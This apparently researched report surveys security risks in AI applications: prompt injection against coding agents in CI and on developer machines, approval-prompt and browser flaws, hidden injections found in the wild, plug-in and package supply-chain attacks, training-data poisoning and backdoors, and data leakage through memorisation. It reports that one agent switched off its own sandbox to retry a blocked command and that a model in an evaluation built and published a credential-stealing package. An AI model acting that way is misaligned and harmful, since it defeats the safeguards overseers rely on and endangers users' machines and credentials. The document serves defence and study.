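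According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his talk, OpenAI handled duplicate issues in two stages. The first stage read and classified a stranger's issue without access to the repository's token. Ordinary code then checked the classification, and the second stage, which held the token, applied the label. Keeping the token away from the untrusted text was sensible, but both stages used the same folder. The first stage could leave an instruction file there, which the second loaded as its own instructions. The file went undetected because the check covered only the classification.

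Anthropic repaired its agent three times over about three months, and each time Meged found another way through:

- The harness had approved a few version-control commands in advance and ran 23 checks for suspicious text, but one approved command could start another program without containing anything the checks looked for.
- After Anthropic removed that command, some commands that only read files still ran without permission. One list named the commands that were safe to run and another confined them to the project folder, but the lists didn't match. A separate feature published the results.
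- With that output closed, the agent could still visit about 98 approved websites without asking. One of them publishes how often people download each item, so the agent could spell out a secret through its choice of items.

The last of these works like the alphabet links that Ayush Paul used against Claude's browsing tool. Each fix closed the hole Meged had reported, but it also showed him where Anthropic now drew the boundary.

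In Google's case, the harness withheld secrets from the process that ran the model's commands, but that process could read them from its parent process. A restriction on which commands could run was also not enforced at execution. Google's advisory gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. According to the notes on the talk, Google redesigned the agent's trust model, while OpenAI split its workflow into two jobs with separate folders and made the workspace read-only.

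Meged advises tracing the agent's output, and anything else the agent can change, to the next program that uses it. A read-only command stops being safe when another component publishes what the command read. STRIDE per element is likely to miss this risk.

Isbarov and colleagues found a similar combination in agents that review pull requests. The workflow copies the contributor's files onto the runner, and the harness then loads the project's instruction file, which the contributor may have added or rewritten. A stranger can therefore write the instructions for the agent that reviews their code. The paper argues that newer models increasingly resist instructions in the text of an issue but treat an instruction file as coming from the project's owner.

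The researchers ran eleven attack scenarios in real GitHub workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent failed to resist at least one high-severity attack, and on GitHub each scenario gave the same outcome in all five runs. The researchers made Google's supplied configuration riskier by changing its trigger to give outsiders' pull requests access to secrets.

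They also compared their results with three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked in the real workflows. The best benchmark, AgentDojo, predicted 4 of those 14, and the other two predicted none. One reason is that GitHub's standard copying step left an access token in a settings file on the runner, and the simulations had no such file. The company would therefore learn little about its pipeline by testing the model alone.

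### A repository with no malicious code in it

On a developer's machine, a person is present and the harness usually requests approval before it does something risky. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows how little these safeguards can help. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI products, and published their demonstration in June.

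A developer clones an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to get it running. The assistant installs the project and tries to use it, but the project stops with an error message that lists a setup command to run first. When the assistant runs the command, a script looks up a value on the internet and executes whatever comes back. In a demonstration of this attack, that gave the attackers remote control of the machine with all the developer's permissions. They could have copied every key in the environment and installed a back door.

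The harmful command was never in the repository, so neither a human reviewer nor a scanner would have found it there. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without changing the project. Hall and Engelbrecht want assistants to show what a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. They do not mention a fix from Anthropic.

The post describes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the term fits poorly because the developer asked the assistant to set up the project, and following the setup instructions is a normal way to do that. A hurried developer who typed the same command would have lost control of the machine too. The assistant makes the attack easier because it treats the error as routine and gets past it without anyone reading the script. The demonstration depends on the assistant having permission to run such commands,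 and the post gives no success rate.

### Approving the wrong file

An approval prompt protects the developer only if it describes the action correctly. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that the prompts of six assistants could fail to do this. The attack uses a symbolic link, a file that only points to another file. A malicious repository contains a link that looks like a project settings file but points outside the project, for instance to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine. The README contains an instruction to add a line to the supposed settings file. If the assistant follows the link, it adds the attacker's key to that list.

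Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the developer a link's harmless name and then changed the file it pointed to. Claude Code did the same, even though it had identified the link in its reasoning as leading to something sensitive. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file and then offered to undo the change, which is too late if the attacker has already logged in. Augment changed the file without asking at all.

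Anthropic rejected the report. It later told Wiz that Claude Code had warned about such links since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for its finding, so the warning may not have covered this case. Wiz says that versions from 2.1.173 onwards find the link's real target and warn the user.

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used GhostApproval in an attack.

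### Browsers inside coding tools

Several assistants now include a web browser so the model can preview a project or read a page. Forever Security tested five of them and published its results in October 2026. An ordinary browser does not let a web page run commands on the computer, let a local file read other files, or let a page choose what the address bar displays. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that each of the five products broke one of these rules.

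In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local page in a project folder could read the rest of the disk. The developer asks the assistant to set up the project, then clicks a link the assistant offers to the page. On Forever's own machine, the page then collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. VS Code and Claude Desktop had incomplete checks meant to confine such pages to the project folder, and Codex had none.

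GitHub Copilot let a page display GitHub's address above a fake login form. In Cursor, a web page hid a command for the agent behind a button, and the developer only had to press Enter to approve it. Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked the command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time, but a threat model shouldn't count a sandbox as a barrier if the agent can switch it off.

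| Finding | Product | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval | Google Antigravity | Fixed, 22 May |
| | Amazon Q Developer | Fixed, 27 May |
| | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0, 5 June |
| | Augment, Windsurf | Report acknowledged, no fix by 8 July |
| | Claude Code | Report rejected, but current versions warn the user |
| Built-in browsers | Cursor | Fixed, 1 October |
| | GitHub Copilot | Fixed, 13 October |
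| | Codex, VS Code | No fix by 29 October |
| | Claude Desktop | No longer listed as open on 29 October |

### Who is responsible for a trusted folder?

When a developer first opens a project, many of these tools ask whether to trust the folder. Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report as outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic and Microsoft gave a similar reason for declining Forever's reports on built-in browsers.

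On this view, the trust boundary is the edge of the folder, and the developer approves the folder once. Everything inside then counts as the developer's own, including links, instructions and web pages. The approval may also cover files added later. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes an attack that arrives in an update to a project the developer trusted months earlier. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google confirmed that their command-line assistants are meant to work this way.

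The researchers think the boundary between the project and the rest of the machine should hold even after the user trusts the folder. A user who agrees to work on a project has not agreed to let it change login keys. Wiz adds that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Forever's Gal Weizman objects to the trust prompt itself, because the tools are unusable until the user accepts it and "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He offers no measurement of this, but in Anthropic's own study most of the paid testers let a dangerous command through.

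The vendors have a good argument in the 0DIN case, because building or testing a project usually runs its code with the developer's full rights, with or without an AI model. Anyone who does this already trusts the project's authors. The argument is weaker for the other two attacks, because developers don't expect to run a stranger's program when they edit a settings file or preview a page, and a correct prompt or an ordinary browser would have protected them.

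The vendors' own practice is also hard to reconcile with treating folder trust as the only boundary, because the tools still ask for permission after the user has trusted the folder. In 2025 Anthropic fixed a flaw that let Claude Code leak data without the user's approval, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. That fix is consistent with a rule that makes users responsible for the actions they approve and vendors responsible for the rest. But Anthropic declined Forever's browser report of 23 July and accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. Wiz claims that most vendors treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six had released a fix.

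Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May, reported that a cloned repository could run code after one keypress in the trust dialog, and with no keypress on CI runners. The vendors' position does not cover the CI case, where no user is present to grant trust and the harness must either assume it or withhold it.

A company that uses these tools can't settle the dispute, but it should write down which risks its supplier excludes, because the company then bears those risks itself. Its developers could be as cautious about clicking "Trust" as they would be about running a stranger's installer, and open unfamiliar projects only on a machine that holds no keys.

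### Attacks in the wild

Guan, Meged, 0DIN, Wiz and Forever demonstrated what an attacker could do, while Nakibly and Babo looked for real attempts. They collected about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, and searched for text that GitHub hides from readers but passes to agents. Language models sorted the results, and the researchers then checked the remaining ones by hand.

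They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, or about one in every 3.3 million items, and four more in the README files of two million popular projects. More than half of the 43 targeted a maintainer's own agent, and about one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the writer had probably read the project's workflow. In July 2026, somebody filed a plausible bug report in Google's Gemini CLI repository. The report contained hidden instructions for the agent that detects duplicates to copy the repository's access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

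These are real attempts in live projects, although the text alone can't show whether its author was a criminal or a researcher hoping for a bounty. The count also understates the total number of attacks, because the search covered only hidden text and would have missed the visible pull request title that Guan used against Anthropic's tool.

To estimate how well the attacks work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models outside GitHub. They report success against only one, a small, fast model that carried out 19% of the attacks. None worked after the researchers removed the HTML comments. The other models' resistance is encouraging, but a project may well choose a small, cheap model to sort thousands of issues.

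Two thirds of the 2,281 hidden messages in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents. For example, an agent might leave a hidden note for other agents that it has claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can forge such a note. Across ten projects, 47 notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. If the calendar library's agents relied on notes of this kind, a stranger could try to mark their own pull request as reviewed.

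Real attackers have also stolen credentials from CI pipelines. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an autonomous bot's week-long campaign against well-known open-source projects, including some of Microsoft's and DataDog's. The bot exploited GitHub Actions workflows to run its own code in several pipelines, and took a token with write access from one of the most popular repositories on GitHub. The AI was the attacker here, so the theft does not show that anyone had taken over a coding assistant. But attackers clearly want the credentials such an assistant holds, and an automated attacker can try many projects in a week.

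## What if the model, its training data or its plug-ins are compromised?

Someone who steals a token with write access to a software project can change what the project's users install. Even users who secure their own systems well may run the altered code, because it comes from a supplier they trust. An AI application has more suppliers than an ordinary program, since strangers also wrote much of the text its model learned from.

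### What an application takes from others

The wholesaler, the hospital and the calendar library's developers depend on some or all of the components below. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Plug-ins add functions to an agent, often as skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. A tool server is a program, often on someone else's computer, that provides tools to an agent.

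| Component | Who can change it | How a deployer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model on a provider's servers | The provider | A fixed set of test inputs gives different results |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever uploads or hosts the file | The hash differs from the one the maker published |
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages the maker collects | Only through the model's behaviour |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors and contributing institutions | An audit of the examples, if the deployer holds them |
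| Software libraries | Their maintainers, or whoever takes over an account | A changed hash, or a public advisory |
| Plug-ins and skills | Whoever controls the repository | The installed code differs from the reviewed version |
| Tool servers | The operator, at any time | Tool descriptions or results change |
| Automatic updates | The vendor, or an intruder in its release process | The version number changes, often after the new code has run |

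Downloaded models deserve the same suspicion as downloaded programs. Pluto Security found a critical flaw (CVE-2026-4372) in Transformers, a popular library for running models, that let attackers run their own code through a model's configuration. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on shared models because training one from scratch takes so much computing power. One tampered file can therefore end up in several products.

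### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's nodule detector retrains it on scans from many hospitals. An insider at one of those hospitals takes 250 scans with nodules, adds the same small mark to each and labels them healthy.

During training, software adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on all the scans, including the 250 with the mark. The mark distinguishes these from genuine scans with nodules, so the model learns to associate it with "healthy". The scans without the mark don't train the model to miss nodules, so it still finds nodules in those. After the update, anyone who can put the mark on a scan can hide a nodule from the detector.

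An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that makes a detector miss nodules in scans carrying a particular mark. If 1 scan in 2,000 carries the mark by chance, a test on 1,000 scans has about a 61% chance of including no marked scans. If the test includes one and the detector misses the nodule, accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

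Directly tampering with a model's weights causes the same difficulty. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. A council can delete a poisoned tender from its retrieval store, but removing a false association from a model usually requires retraining it.

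### How few documents are enough

Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They gave the larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random.

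Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

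The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when they included a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results have limits. Gibberish is conspicuous, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text. It is also unknown whether subtler behaviour, such as an agent leaking keys only in certain repositories, would take more documents. The largest commercial models are also far bigger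 than 13 billion parameters. Deployers still shouldn't assume that a huge training set makes a few hundred bad documents harmless.

### Poisoned medical data

False medical statements in training data can do harm without any trigger, because a model may repeat them whenever the subject comes up. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by planting medical misinformation in The Pile, a public training set. According to NYU Langone, the academic medical centre behind the study, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Carew, who summarised the paper for the medical digest JournalFeed, notes that it used only one training set. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of false documents may be more informative than the percentage.

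Most of The Pile's medical terms come from the research archive PubMed, as the supplement to Alber and colleagues' paper shows. Outsiders can't edit PubMed, so an attacker would probably use less controlled parts of The Pile, such as web pages.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, considered who inside a health system could plant such data. They built eight scenarios from 41 earlier studies and state that none is a documented incident. In one, an insider with access to the PACS adds 250 to 300 images to a training set of a million, so that a pneumonia detector misses cases in one demographic group. They estimate that the hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice the errors, which would resemble known inequalities in care.

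In another scenario, 200 to 500 fake patients visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted histories. AI note-taking software records them as genuine, and the health system later trains its models on them. The paper estimates the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but gives the scenario a low confidence rating and reports no known precedent.

According to the paper, 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Those figures come from laboratory experiments, many of them on standard collections of everyday photographs. The paper's detection times are expert judgements. A hospital can therefore use the scenarios to list the people who can contribute training data, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

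### Tampering with a coding assistant

In July 2025, an outsider added text to the public repository for Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that runs as an extension to the VS Code editor. The outsider exploited a GitHub token in Amazon's build system that had broader permissions than it needed. Amazon then published the altered extension as version 1.84.0. The added text contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the instructions from running, withdrew the version and released a clean one. Users received the compromised version from Amazon itself, without opening a suspicious repository or clicking on anything.

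Plug-ins from other developers are riskier still. Red Hat (2026) warns that they inherit all the user's permissions, and that a plug-in may call a script that calls an outside server, even though the user agreed only to install the plug-in. Marketplaces try to limit this risk by pinning, which means reviewing one version of a plug-in and recording its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

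In September 2026 the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four leading coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, did not check that the plug-in code they received matched the pinned version they had requested. A pin identifies a reviewed snapshot of the code by its hash. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could give different code a name identical to that hash. Git, the version-control program the agents use, then chose the code with that name over the reviewed snapshot, and the agent reported a normal installation. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

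Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, so when a marketplace pinned a newer version, an attacker's code could reach people who had installed the plug-in long before, without any action on their part. An attacker could publish a harmless plug-in and change it later, or take over someone else's repository. In earlier research, AIR had spread its own plug-in to more than 26,000 agents and reported takeovers of 925 skills that 134,000 agents used.

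AIR reported the flaw to the four vendors in June. Version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and version 0.146.0 of Codex contain fixes, but Microsoft had released none for Copilot when AIR published. According to IlSoftware.it, GitHub replied that its site rejects names that imitate hashes, but the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plug-ins hosted elsewhere. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. *Plugin4Shell: the safety lock that never checked itself* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as one line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

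The earlier Amazon Q case makes it hard to accept AIR's claim that this is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells a plug-in marketplace that it says was unaffected. But AIR is right on its central point that a marketplace can't guarantee what an agent installs if the agent doesn't check.

Pinning a skill to a reviewed version is also only as safe as the review. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them from one attacker. That is a small share, but a malicious skill is likely to work once someone installs it. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes a test in which 2,826 hostile skill files succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on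 Qwen Code.

### Packages that models invent

Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone registers one of these names on PyPI or npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript, and waits for an assistant to recommend it again. Any developer or agent that follows the recommendation then installs the attacker's code.

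Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript and checked whether the packages they named existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models did not. The models invented 205,474 different names. The team also reran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore query the same model and register the names it repeats most often.

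Newer measurements suggest that the problem persists, but the rate depends on the models tested and the counting method. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python package names generated by eight models were invented. Some of these models are very small, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of its 100,896 names, so the average is a poor guide to a large commercial assistant. The figure would have been 32.3% if modules that come with Python, which have no entry in the registry, had been counted as inventions. In July 2026 an independent researcher published a repeat of Spracklen's study with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five invented the same 127 names, and 53 of those were still free to register in April.

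A security researcher registered a harmless, empty package under a Python package name that AI models often invent. The package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months and appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's project, according to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026). Automated mirrors and scanners inflate download counts, so the number of people at risk was probably much lower. The company's instructions are better evidence of the risk, because somebody there had evidently copied the name without checking it.

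Criminals have also exploited coding assistants' package recommendations, though not necessarily with invented package names. In a case the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with a coding assistant, and the assistant then recommended a poisoned PyPI package. Trent writes that the package stole GitHub credentials and that the attacker then released a worm into about 100 internal repositories at the developer's company.

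### What the remedies miss

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since it was signed. It would reveal weights altered on a download site, but it would not have helped users of Amazon Q, because Amazon's own release process published the tampered version. A signature also can't reveal that a model was trained on poisoned data before its maker signed it.

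Pinning keeps a component at the version a team has reviewed, provided the software checks that the component it loads matches the pinned one. It also keeps any flaws the reviewer missed and delays security fixes. The wholesaler can't check its rented model against a hash because it never receives the weights. It can at most ask for a dated version and trust the provider not to change it.

An inventory lists each component with its version and source. It would have let the calendar library's company quickly find who was running a version of Codex older than 0.146.0. But an inventory only helps once somebody else has discovered a problem, and it can't list training data that the supplier keeps secret.

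Provenance records show who supplied each training example and what happened to it afterwards. If the detector's manufacturer learned about the insider, it could use these records to remove that hospital's scans and retrain. The records would not have exposed the insider beforehand, because contributing scans was part of the insider's job. In the fake-patient scenario, the records would be accurate, because a clinician did see the person who told the false story.

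Tests for triggers find only the ones the tester thinks of. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so a tester who tries a similar phrase is unlikely to discover it. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 40 billion two-token triggers, far too many to try. A more practical check for a hospital is to compare error rates across scanners, contributing sites and patient groups. This would probably expose a detector that misses pneumonia in one group, but not one that responds to an unknown mark.

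Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models, including older versions and other vendors' products, and having clinicians review cases where they disagree. They have not validated the idea, and it would fail if all the models had learned from the same poisoned data. Alber and colleagues check a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This can catch a false claim about a known drug, but not an omitted warning.

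A company can stage updates by installing a new version on a few machines and waiting before extending it to the rest. This would limit the damage from an openly destructive update, but a backdoor would go unnoticed if nothing triggered it during the trial. Waiting can also delay security fixes. ITPro reports that Amazon's fix for GhostApproval reached most customers automatically, but those who blocked updates had to install it themselves. A company might reasonably install security fixes within a day and hold other updates for two weeks.

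Delaying installation is especially useful for packages. During a security evaluation that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 found that fictional setup instructions named a Python package that didn't exist. The model created the package with code that stole credentials and published it on PyPI. Trent reports that fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. A rule against installing packages less than a week old would have kept it off a developer's machine.

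*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model generates them. This can block unregistered names, but a name passes the check once an attacker registers it. For this reason, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended. An attacker can also get past a waiting period for new packages by registering a harmless package and changing it months later. A list of approved packages and versions gives better protection, but an employee has to review every addition.

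## How does confidential data leak through ordinary use and through queries?

An application can leak confidential data even when nobody has tampered with its components or injected instructions like those in EchoLeak. In ordinary use, people and software copy the data to places where more people can read it, such as search results, a provider's logs or a shared index. An outsider can also query a model and infer training or stored data from its answers. Better permissions and fewer copies reduce leaks through ordinary use, but they do little about a model that reveals its training data to people who are allowed to query it.

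### Files that nobody was meant to find

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. In many organisations those permissions cover far more than anyone intended, because someone once shared a site with the whole company or nobody has reviewed a group's membership for years. Microsoft describes this kind of oversharing as one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot.

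John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a fictional sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no figures.

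An Australian government trial of Copilot provides better evidence. It ran from January to June 2024 with 7,600 participants, according to IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings*. The official evaluation, DTA's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, reports that Copilot let some participants open documents they should not have had permission to access. Staff had not classified or stored these documents properly. One participant called this a data management issue and "not a Copilot issue".

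That account of the cause is fair, but Copilot still changed the risk. Bargury points out that companies relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, and an agent removes that effort. One question can now turn up a misplaced salary file that would have taken a day to find. Before deployment, a company can log in as an ordinary employee, ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and disciplinary cases, and correct the permissions on any confidential files that appear.

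Confidentiality labels add a second control, but they can also fail. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes a fault that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though administrators had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft blamed a coding error and said it had dealt with the problem. The emails were in each user's own folders, so the fault did not expose them to colleagues.

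Connecting another supplier's assistant creates more copies. Some connectors fetch a file from Microsoft's servers on request, while others copy files into the supplier's index in advance. If a manager withdraws an employee's access to a file, the index may still let the employee read it until the next update. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests from May 2026 on ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. None opened a file that the user had no access to, but all three read a labelled file that a Microsoft rule kept from Copilot. When a site restriction blocked a user from a file, Claude Enterprise still revealed that the file existed and summarised it from search metadata.

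Microsoft sells a competing product and chose the tests. The rule was configured to block Copilot, so it unsurprisingly did not stop other companies' tools, but a customer could easily assume that it applied to them all. Copilot itself read an unlabelled file that contained sensitive information.

### Patient identifiers in scans

The header of a DICOM file can identify the patient in many ways. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists the name, date of birth, accession number (the hospital's number for the examination), institution, referring doctor, device serial number and scan date, among hundreds of possible fields. The DICOM standard includes a profile that specifies which fields software should remove and which technical settings it should keep.

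Cleaning the header doesn't remove all patient details, because some scanners also write them into the image. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* warns that the usual tools miss this "burnt-in" text because they focus on metadata. Some files consist entirely of such text, as when a scanner saves an examination summary as an image.

The *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) tested tools for removing identifying information on a shared set of scans with synthetic patient details. One entry, described in *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), used fixed rules and removed every patient, staff and hospital name, but missed about 1% of the identifying information, almost all of it in addresses. At that rate, a hospital producing 200 scans a day, each with ten identifying items, would leave 20 items in place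 every day. Machine learning reduced the misses but also deleted much more harmless text. The paper calls better removal of text burned into images the most pressing remaining problem.

People can check a small set of images by eye. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, which studied a congenital heart defect using scans from 84 patients, combined automated checks of the headers with visual inspection of the images. The researchers kept each patient's scan date, as well as the age and sex they needed to match patients with controls. If the condition is rare, an acquaintance might recognise a patient from those three facts.

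A hospital that sends images to an outside model needs to remove identifiers first. *OsiriXGPT*, a plug-in for viewing scans, does this on the radiologist's workstation. It converts each image to a JPEG without the metadata, then uses character recognition to find and mask text before sending anything to OpenAI. Masking would also hide some of the handwritten labels that misled models in the pen-mark study, but it could remove a marker that distinguishes the left side of the body from the right.

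### Keys in source code

If a developer leaves a database password in a settings file, a coding assistant may send it to the model's provider in a prompt without anyone noticing. The password then appears in any log that stores the prompt.

In 2023 Samsung restricted the use of generative AI tools after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT while using it in an ordinary way, for help with their work. This is the best-known leak of this general kind, though nobody has said that the code included keys.

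The calendar library's company can keep keys in a separate secrets store and prevent the assistant from reading settings files. If a key reaches a provider, the company should replace it so that all copies of the old key stop working, but a patient has no equivalent remedy when a diagnosis leaks.

### What a deletion promise covers

Suppose a supplier asks the wholesaler to delete an invoice that shows the owner's home address. Deleting the email and the PDF may leave several other copies.

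| Copy | Who may read it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | The wholesaler's developers | When the log expires |
| Search index | Anyone whose search reaches it | When someone updates the index |
| Cached answer | The next person with the same question, if the cache ignores permissions | When the cache expires |
| Provider's log | Provider staff who investigate abuse or faults | At the end of the contract's retention period |
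| Support ticket | The software supplier's support staff | When the supplier deletes the ticket |
| Backup | Administrators | When a newer backup replaces it |
| Fine-tuned model | Indirectly, anyone who can query it | When the company retrains or retires the model |

A provider's promise not to train on customer data only keeps that data out of the provider's models. A promise of zero retention covers the provider's log but not the wholesaler's, and a promise about where data is stored doesn't limit how long it stays there. In the Australian trial, Microsoft gave assurances that user data would stay in Australia and would not be used to train models. DTA found that participants still differed in how well they understood the arrangements and how much they trusted them, and some agencies banned sensitive information from Copilot.

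Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect Enterprise customers or API customers with zero-retention agreements. A company can avoid this risk only by not sending the data or by ensuring the provider never stores it.

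Stored conversations need the same permissions as stored files. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate session memory for each authenticated user of a patient-facing chatbot. Otherwise the chatbot might reveal one patient's history when answering another patient's question.

OWASP advises against keeping passwords in a system prompt, and Goh and colleagues advise against keeping either passwords or patient data there. They cite an experiment in which continuing an attack on the system prompt over several turns raised the average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%.

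### What a model memorises

A language model may memorise a training passage, storing it almost word for word, when that is the easiest way to predict the next token. This is most likely when the passage appears many times in the training data, but it can also happen to a passage from a single document. Someone who types the beginning of a memorised passage may receive the rest.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that querying GPT-2 can reveal text it was trained on. They generated a large amount of text with the model, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them (34%) were training text. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. The 34% is a share of the passages selected as suspicious, not of the training data, and it can't be applied to current models, which are much larger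 than GPT-2.

Models that generate images can also memorise their training data. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), Dar and colleagues trained such models on medical scans. Their copy-detection software classed about 37% of the patient data as memorised and 69% of the generated images as copies of patient data. This matters to a hospital that wants to share synthetic scans because it believes they show no real patient. A nodule detector poses much less risk because it returns only a location and a probability.

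### Was this patient in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has all or most of a record tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Models are often more confident on examples they were trained on, so in the simplest attack, the attacker submits the record and guesses "member" if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

Two error rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Membership advantage is the difference between them:

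advantage = TPR − FPR.

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of zero.

Two membership inference attacks can have the same advantage, which is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), but reveal very different amounts about an individual. If an attack flags 60% of members and 50% of non-members, its advantage is 10 percentage points, but a positive result is only 1.2 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so it is almost no evidence about any one person. An attack that flags 11% of members and 1% of non-members has the same advantage, but a positive result is 11 times as likely for a member. Researchers therefore increasingly report the TPR at a low fixed FPR.

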